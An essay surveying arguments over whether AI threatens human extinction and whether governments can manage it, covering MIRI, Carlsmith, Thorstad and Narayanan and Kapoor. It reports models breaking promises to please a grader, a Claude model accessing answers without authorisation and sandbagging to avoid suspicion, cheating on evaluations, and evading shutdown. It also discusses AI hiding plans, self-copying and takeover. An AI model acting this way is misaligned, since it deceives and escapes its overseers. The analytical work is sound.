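# Whether artificial intelligence threatens life on Earth, and why governments cannot be relied on alone to manage it

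## What the two claims mean

The first claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill most or all people, or damage life on Earth as a whole. The second is that governments, even well-meaning ones, cannot reliably prevent this by themselves. Neither claim implies the other. Someone may believe that AI could cause human extinction but trust governments to stop it in time, or may think extinction far-fetched but doubt that governments can keep up with the technology.

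### Catastrophe, extinction and the living world

People often mean different things by the first claim. Some mean a global catastrophe, an event that seriously harms people worldwide but that humanity survives. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 3–6% of the world's population, was one. Others mean human extinction. Still others mean damage to life on Earth as a whole, including other species and the physical conditions they need.

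Each reading needs its own evidence. A war or an engineered disease that killed nine people in ten would leave some 800 million alive, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill those survivors or stop them from having children. Human extinction also need not harm the rest of nature, since a virus that infected only humans could end the species and leave forests and oceans unharmed. Conversely, AI-run industry might ruin ecosystems on a vast scale while humans lived on.

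The quality of the evidence also varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, found robust real-world evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media and software weaknesses. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, it had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A documented cyberattack therefore shows that AI can do harm, but it lends only some support to fears of a global catastrophe and very little to a forecast of extinction.

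Scholars also use the term "existential risk", which cuts across these readings. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, applied it to any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. His definition excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover. In 2022 the US Congress chose a narrower meaning for the U.S. Code, covering only risks that could end in human extinction. Here, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for example under a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. An extinction risk is the narrower risk that every human dies. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, pointed out that humanity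 will die out at some point, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early.

### AI systems in late 2026

The leading AI systems are general-purpose models, software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can perform many kinds of tasks. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 scientists and other experts. Much of the current concern is about agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The panel cited a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. In March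 2024, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

AI also does a growing part of the work of building its successors. The Next Web puts Claude's share of Anthropic's code at 80%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher figure. Research judgement has been slower to automate, but Claude is improving. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding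 sessions, found that people still typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The United Nations panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will stay within their instructions, and noted laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

### From Butler to the Statement on AI Risk

The worry predates the computer. In June 1863 the writer Samuel Butler sent a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He applied the idea of evolution to machines and concluded that people were creating their own successors. Butler expected humans to survive, but to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. They would probably live better for it, since the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. That dependence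 would last until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought very remote. He nevertheless urged the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun. Butler was describing what is now called loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, though his version involved no killing. His reason for expecting humans to survive is weaker now, because although machines still need people to make chips and run power stations, they need them less and less to write software.

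The mathematician Alan Turing took up this idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, and credited Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them "to take control" at some stage. Later writers, including Bostrom, developed this remark into a detailed argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every mental task.

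On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement is about extinction, the second of the three readings, and gives no mechanism, probability or date. It also does not specify who should act, though in the press release Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called on both the AI industry and governments to do so.

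The computer scientist Timnit Gebru complained that the warning came from people who had invested billions of dollars in AI companies, and other sceptics feared that speculation about the future would distract from harms already under way. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from a Washington research institute, accepted the danger in principle but called it remote, partly because there was no evidence that agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That argument is now out of date, but the commentary's point about priorities does not depend on it, because officials with limited money and staff still have to choose between addressing present harms and preventing ones that may never happen.

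### Misuse, misalignment and gradual loss of influence

People who expect disaster disagree about how it would happen. In misuse, people deliberately cause harm with AI's help, for instance by having it find weaknesses in a power grid's software or guide a novice through making a pathogen. In misalignment, an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and could cause harm even if nobody involved wanted it to. Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations panel, referred to both in a United Nations (2026) press release, saying that there is no scientific guarantee against catastrophic harm from AI, whether the systems cause it by themselves or are used by people with bad intentions.

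How close misalignment is to causing loss of control is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities, but its evidence stops before December 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Anthropic has described a future in which AI systems build their successors without human help. According to The Decoder, the company is unsure whether it could solve alignment under those conditions, and fears that rare cases of misalignment would compound "until we lose control of them".

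A third group of writers expects no such moment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how an existential catastrophe could follow from the slow erosion of human influence over society's main systems. Ordinary incentives would be enough to cause this, without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in capability. A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that the gradual accounts all assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If progress stalled, the loss of power might stall too, and people would have time to respond.

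These are three separate problems for a government. Misuse has culprits, and police and intelligence services exist to find them. With misalignment, a government would naturally target the developer, who may not know that anything is wrong. Gradual loss of influence has no culprit, because it results from a very large number of individually reasonable decisions by firms, consumers and officials, including the government's own decisions to hand over its work to AI.

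### What "not alone" means

In the second claim, "alone" means that state actors rely on their own staff, information and powers, and non-state actors merely obey. A state actor is a national government, its agencies or armed forces, or a body made up of governments. Non-state actors are people and organisations outside government: companies, scientists, employees, people who bring court claims, insurers, campaign groups and outside evaluators, which are organisations independent of a developer that test its models or review its safety claims.

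Some people think governments can manage AI on their own. Only states can pass binding laws, force companies to allow inspections or sign treaties, and they already require independent assessment of medicines and aircraft. Hendrycks cited the world's cooperation against nuclear war as a precedent for AI. On this view, better-staffed governments with stronger powers would fix weak oversight without depending on anyone's goodwill.

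Others think state involvement makes matters worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that rules written too early can entrench measures that do not work. Powerful firms can bend regulators to their own interests. A government that controls advanced AI may turn it against its citizens or its rivals, and the United Nations panel warned that concentrating AI capabilities in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". Neither group of experts concluded that states should stay out. People who do must rely on self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own rules, or on markets and open research.

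"Not alone" is the position between these two, that governments are necessary but not sufficient. The case that they are not sufficient is that companies hold much of the knowledge. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the panel. The case that governments are necessary is that little binds the companies, which decide for themselves which capabilities are too dangerous to release, without a standard evaluation or external check. It would count against this position if a government contained a comparable danger with its own staff and powers, or if a danger shrank because governments kept away.

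### Five ways a state can fail

One case may show several of these failures at once.

1. The state does not see the danger. Most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow rapid change in AI, the United Nations panel found, and some models can recognise when someone is testing them. Official assessments can also be slow. The U.S. Code requires a report to Congress on global catastrophic risk within a year of December 2022 and then once every ten years. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubled every seven months, it would double 17 times between one such report and the next.

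2. The state sees the danger but does not act. Officials face what both expert reports call an evidence dilemma: if they wait for clear proof of harm, it may arrive too late to be of use. Familiar threats have met with delay as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* described the US government as slow to respond to both pandemics and climate change.

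3. The state acts but reverses course. International AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on safety, and by the Paris summit of 2025, as Brookings noted, policymakers had moved away from existential risk. One level of government can also undo the work of another. In the United States this can happen through preemption, a federal law overriding the laws of individual states.

4. The state cannot bind other states. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. A law passed anywhere else reaches little of it, and neither of the two can legislate for the other. A treaty could bind both, but only with verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply.

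5. The state is itself a source of the danger. Attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Good intentions are no protection here. A government that fears a rival may hurry its own developers along, or give its armed forces systems that nobody fully understands, and regard both as defence.

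## The argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, it will kill everyone. MIRI is a non-profit that has studied the control of advanced AI for two decades. Its essay *The Problem* (2024) makes the same argument and reports that the institute's research leaders put the probability of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

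The argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone goes much further than the Statement on AI Risk. Its conclusion depends on all five of its premises: that AI can far surpass humans, that very capable AI acts towards goals, that training does not reliably instil the intended goals, that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and that humans would lose the resulting conflict.

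### The five premises

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. One of its examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, which trained from scratch without human games and surpassed every human player within three days. Hardware also leaves plenty of room to exceed human abilities. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can often get more computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. AI systems that do AI research could then speed up their own improvement.

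Go is a favourable example because it has fixed rules and every game ends in a clear result, while science and politics are messier. But the danger may not require superintelligence. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could also threaten humanity if they ran much of the economy and controlled weapons.

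In the premise about goals, MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term result, whether or not it has feelings or desires. Stockfish, the leading chess program, behaves like this. It always plays to win, and if an opponent blocks one plan it switches to another. Long real-world projects constantly run into obstacles, so a system that can complete them must be similarly persistent, and customers will pay for that. The day-long software tasks that agents now finish are partial evidence for this. However, persistence at an assigned task may end when the task does, and the argument depends on systems having goals that outlast their assignments.

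An AI system's goals could be wrong because developers do not write them in directly. Instead, a training process adjusts a very large network until its outputs score well, and developers cannot read the result as they could read ordinary software. They may reward the wrong thing, because human values are too complicated to specify. They may also reward the right thing and still get a system that pursues something else, which MIRI considers the more basic problem. MIRI compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped humans to pass on their genes, and humans ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

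The analogy between evolution and AI training is imperfect, since evolution had no foresight and developers can correct the problems they see. MIRI replies that what developers see may mislead them, because a system that would seize power if it could has a good reason to behave well until then. No test in a safe setting can therefore rule out that a system would seize power. Engineers normally make technology reliable by letting it fail and trying again, but they might not get a second try with a superintelligence, because the first failure could kill everyone.

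The fourth premise, instrumental convergence, explains why the wrong goals would be dangerous even if they had nothing to do with people. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares an AI system to a driver, since drivers have many destinations but almost all of them need to stop for fuel. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it is less likely to succeed if someone shuts it down or changes its goals, and more likely to succeed with more computers, energy and materials. Humans are in the way because they use resources and could build a second superintelligence with different goals. The system would therefore have reason to hide its plans, copy itself to places nobody knows about and stop depending on human labour. It would not be acting out of malice, and MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site.

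The economic law of comparative advantage suggests that a superintelligence might keep humans as trading partners, since even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with someone weaker. MIRI answers that the law fails when the stronger side gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it. For example, people stopped giving horses food and shelter in exchange for work once they had cars.

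In describing a conflict between AI and humans, MIRI asks readers to imagine, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never rest and think ten thousand times faster than humans. Each would do about two hundred years of thinking a week. MIRI concedes that they would still have to wait for experiments, but expects them to find shortcuts and win through better technology, whatever weapons they chose. Critics who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy doubt that any system would gain such a lead before people noticed.

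If all five premises hold, superintelligent AI would kill everyone whether a company or an army built it, and whether or not it was built in a democracy. One government also could not protect its citizens by regulating its own companies, which is why MIRI wants a worldwide halt.

### What the numbers can and cannot tell

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that each step of a similar argument would come true by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had.

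1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what they could do with power: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
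4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. This is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, is about 5%. If Carlsmith had put each of the six premises at 90%, the result would have been 53%. He described his figures as unstable. Low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Progress since then makes his first two figures look low. Setting both to 100% and keeping the others unchanged gives about 10%.

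Carlsmith's 5% is not comparable with MIRI's 90%, because it covers the permanent loss of human power by a set date, which people might survive. It also allows for failed attempts and people's response to them. He thought early, smaller accidents could lead to recalls, laws and international agreements before anything irreversible happened.

Yudkowsky has criticised this way of estimating, calling the error the multiple stage fallacy, and Carlsmith himself acknowledged several of the method's dangers. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each additional step lowers the final probability. Six steps at 90% give 53%, and twelve give 28%, even if the extra steps only describe the same events in more detail. It is also hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true. Anyone estimating step 4 should picture a world in which safe systems have proved much harder to build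 than dangerous ones that look attractive, and in which companies badly want to use them. Serious accidents would hardly be surprising in that world. Finally, the catastrophe could happen in some other way even if one of the steps turned out false, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for this.

There is still a case for multiplying probabilities, because some outcomes require many things to go wrong, and a single overall guess can hide this. Carlsmith also recast the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted this was a weak check, because he already had the longer version in mind and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

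Cappelen and colleagues start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If there is no plateau, the systems' goals may give them no reason to destroy people (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the ones that would (oversight). Humanity is lost only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the previous ones have failed, the risk is 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6%. The paper gives other combinations too:

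| Outlook | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk that humanity does not survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

"Not surviving" here includes a drastic fall in population and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices. The period considered is a few thousand years, long enough for small risks of oversight failing to add up. If a safety system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in 2,000 years would be about 86%.

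A ban faces a different difficulty, because every country and company gains by continuing while the others stop. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents might change this, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power in the United States. If so, safety engineers who prevent a moderate accident might also prevent the ban that would have followed it.

These calculations cannot show whether MIRI or its critics are right, because the result depends on which probabilities are multiplied. Cappelen and colleagues list four protections, any one of which is enough for humanity to survive. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk that all four fail is 6%. MIRI thinks survival requires developers to find a way to instil goals, apply it correctly at the first attempt and do so in every project that gets that far. Four such requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met, would give a 6% chance of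 survival. People often say 50% when they have no idea, so the same ignorance can produce a 6% risk or a 94% risk. The evidence for each step matters more than the calculation.

### Do models learn the goals their developers intend?

The premise about training is the easiest to test on existing systems, but it is still hard to test, because a model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever earns a high score behave identically as long as what the developers want also earns a high score. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts and training reinforces what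 scored well. These versions had received no safety training.

The researchers generated thousands of fictitious documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets. In one set the grader rewarded a harmless habit, such as using double quotation marks in code, and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. In the other set the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party liked and never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The team then compared how often each copy used double quotation marks:

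gap = rate when the grader wants them and leadership does not − rate when leadership wants them and the grader does not

A positive gap means that the model's behaviour favours its grader. The team did this for three coding habits, and with users and a fictional European law as well as leadership, which required training 36 copies of each stage of o3. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some kinds of task and doubtful on others.

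In another test, this time of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping its promise and completing its task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. The difference was much smaller for an early version, which broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late version recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, and then made the promise and broke it.

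The evidence is limited to one training run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks, and o3 is an old model by now. The researchers also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. They tested it on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, leadership and the user respectively. It identified the first two correctly, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader.

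Newer models show related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite METR, another outside evaluator, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

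This evidence supports the premise that training can give a model a stand-in for the intended goal. But the stand-in here is approval, which is very different from world domination. The 9% figure is mildly reassuring evidence that a model of this kind will mostly keep its promises if its grader rewards honesty. The danger comes when people can no longer judge the model's work or don't check it. Højmark and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme case, a model might try to take over the process that rewards it, but their experiments did not test for that.

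### From wanting power to taking all of it

The step from a flawed goal to the ruin of humanity is the weakest in the argument. David Thorstad's philosophical critique *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims that most writers treat as one. The mildest is that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue power. The argument for extinction or permanent disempowerment depends on a third, much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

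The mildest claim does not establish the others, though it is hard to deny. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system may likewise have several goals that restrain each other. Misalignment alone is not enough to make it disempower humans, since a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned too. It would have to care very little about human disempowerment, or care about something else enough to outweigh that concern.

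Thorstad doubts that training will produce anything so extreme. The standard examples of misdirected goals come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Language models understand instructions much better. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

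That exchange proves little. MIRI had already objected that a system can pass an ethics test without sharing the values behind it. The version of o3 that broke its promise, for example, could state what leadership wanted and still did the opposite. But a broken promise about a file-editing tool is no evidence that a model would sacrifice humanity for its task, and nobody has shown how far such behaviour would go in a much more capable system.

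Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues imagined an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the total reward from the best plan that starts in *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being there already. E averages over the rewards the agent might have, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The fraction in front keeps the result finite. So a state has a lot of power if an agent there could do well under many different goals.

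Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of distributing rewards among states, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer. An agent that has been shut down cannot leave that state and has no options, so under most distributions an agent does better by avoiding shutdown. From this, Turner and colleagues conjectured that the best strategies for an agent that cares about the distant future tend to involve gathering resources at the expense of others.

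Thorstad objects that power in this sense is harmless in itself, since an agent trying to save the whales also does better with more options. He then changes the example by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland contains many options, so by the same theorem going there is the agent's best choice under most distributions of rewards. Unless adding Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe, counting options is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

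His last objection is to the word "most". Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will shut down. Most ways of shuffling these values among the states would produce an agent that avoids shutdown, but that is little evidence about the original agent, whose values came from its training. Similarly, a person who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, but the number of bad options does not make a decent person likely to choose one.

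These objections refute the claim that a takeover follows from mathematics alone, but they do not show that a takeover is unlikely, because much depends on what training produces. *Instrumental Convergence* assumes a system with a vast number of strange preferences, some of which no amount of resources could satisfy. If such a system gave human welfare no weight, it would have reason to take everything. A system that gave human welfare substantial weight, or that had modest wants, might have no such reason. These doubts mainly affect the third and fourth steps of Carlsmith's calculation. Halving the probability of either step would lower his total from about 5% to 2.6%.

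Humans could also lose power without dying out. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems take over the Earth and leave people to live in something like a wildlife refuge. Extinction would follow only if the systems also wanted the refuge's resources or still saw its inhabitants as a threat.

### Who has to prove what

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, Bengio replied to people who think there is nothing to worry about. Some of them say that AI only predicts the next word, or will never be conscious or truly intelligent. He answered that the risk depends on what a system can do and what it aims at, and that a system could be dangerous without being conscious. Others think human-level AI is decades away. He replied that most AI researchers, including him, had thought ChatGPT's abilities were decades away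 before it appeared, and that laws and treaties can also take decades to put in place. The progress of AI agents since then has strengthened that reply.

He responded to the hope that superintelligent AI would be kind by saying that deals between two parties last only while neither can be confident of defeating the other. He also noted that an AI system could acquire the goal of preserving itself simply because somebody gave it that goal. A small minority of people would welcome AI rulers, and one of them might give an AI that goal. This argument avoids part of Thorstad's criticism because it does not depend on how goals arise in training, but it does not show that the system would go as far as disempowering everyone.

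Bengio disputed another objection, that companies have every reason to build well-behaved products. He pointed to fossil fuel companies and the drug thalidomide as cases in which profit and the public interest diverged. He also described how a well-meant design could fail. Developers might give a system a goal and a set of safety rules written in ordinary language. If the goal is difficult to achieve within the rules, the system will search for interpretations of the rules that permit what the goal requires, much as a company's lawyers search for loopholes in tax law. Legislators can close a loophole after a company has used it, but there might not be many chances to correct a superintelligence.

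Sceptics also compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes even a tiny probability decisive. Bengio thought the comparison failed because the probabilities were not tiny. The median estimate in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. He conceded that such figures are subjective and cannot determine policy on their own, but he gave them some weight, as people do with economists' long-range forecasts.

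These exchanges reflect a disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad holds that a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs an equally strong argument, particularly when governments are acting on it and could be spending the effort on poverty or global health. Bengio holds that when everyone's life is at stake, those who see no danger should produce the strong evidence. Both demands are reasonable, and they suit different decisions. A risk of a few per cent is enough to justify research, independent testing and emergency preparations. A worldwide halt is a much bigger step because it would delay any benefits of more advanced AI for medicine and science. The case for a halt therefore depends far more on whether MIRI is right about the weakest premise.

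## The argument that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can stay in control of AI without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough. They make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still transform society. They expect AI's transformation of society to take decades, with people and institutions deciding how much AI systems may do. If they are right, the argument that AI threatens human extinction fails because no AI system would gain the means to win a conflict with humanity.

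### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method, such as the large language model, from developing products that use it and from people adopting those products. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in only a few hours, because it played against itself and its mistakes did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and retraining, but this took more than two decades, because at each stage developers could put the cars only on roads they could handle safely.

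Hospitals have good reason to be just as careful. The software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests its predictions could be partly based on the doctor's own diagnosis.

People can be slow to adopt a technology even where mistakes do little harm. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how people worked. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to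 ChatGPT, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

Those figures are old, and AI is now far more capable and popular, but the wider economy still shows little disruption. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who is much more worried than they are about AI's dangers but agrees with them about jobs. He found that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable.

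Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research without persuading customers or regulators. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the online forum LessWrong, argues that gradual early effects would not show that AI will continue to follow the pattern of earlier technologies.

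### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor next distinguish what an AI system can do from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they compare AI with people who use AI rather than with people working unaided. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters for safety because a system without much power might try to talk people into giving it more.

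Narayanan and Kapoor want to use ordinary safeguards to keep very capable AI systems from gaining power, whereas those who fear superintelligence usually assume such systems will gain it and concentrate on giving them the right goals. Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Operators can monitor it, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit. They can also apply the computer-security principle of least privilege, which gives each program access only to what it needs. Having a person approve every action works less well, because the approver soon stops checking the actions or a less careful competitor takes the business.

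Companies would need a reason to use these controls. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some of the pressure to come from customers, who have little use for unreliable AI, and the rest from liability, inspections and licences. They give the example of the self-driving car company Cruise, which was more aggressive than Waymo, had a worse safety record, and fell behind partly because it lost its licence. They concede that such pressures worked less well on social media companies, because it was hard to prove which harms the companies had caused and regulators acted slowly.

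Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a badly misaligned system would stay in use long enough to be trusted with anything important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off. MIRI answers that a clever system would behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, argue that AI can help detect it, and add that the outside controls would still be in place.

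This is the weakest part of the argument. People will come to trust an AI system that has worked well for years, and its owners will be tempted to remove controls that slow it down. Armed forces may feel this temptation most, because a rival might remove its controls first. The essay explicitly leaves out military AI, so its reassurance does not cover one of the main ways a state could itself become a danger.

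### AI's dependence on people

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, draws on biology to respond to the Statement on AI Risk. All four work in AI research, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. They reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

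When one species destroys another, it competes for the same resources, hunts the other or ruins its environment. Richards and colleagues think none of these applies to AI at present. People supply AI with its energy, chips and data centres, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from mining and shipping to power stations and chip factories. Robotics has advanced much more slowly than software, and the essay describes each major step towards such an economy as a natural checkpoint at which people could intervene.

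This is a strong argument against sudden extinction caused by a system that still needs human workers. It is weaker over the long run, because such a system could cooperate until it no longer needed them. The checkpoints also help only if somebody stops at them, and companies have commercial reasons to automate each stage. The Devonian example is also worrying, because the plants caused a mass extinction without intelligence or intent, by changing the air.

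Richards and colleagues accept that AI could kill millions of people, for instance if an army connected a flawed system to nuclear weapons. But they conclude that extinction by a rogue superintelligence does not deserve the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. They point out that governments spend little on preventing asteroid strikes, although an asteroid could also end humanity.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

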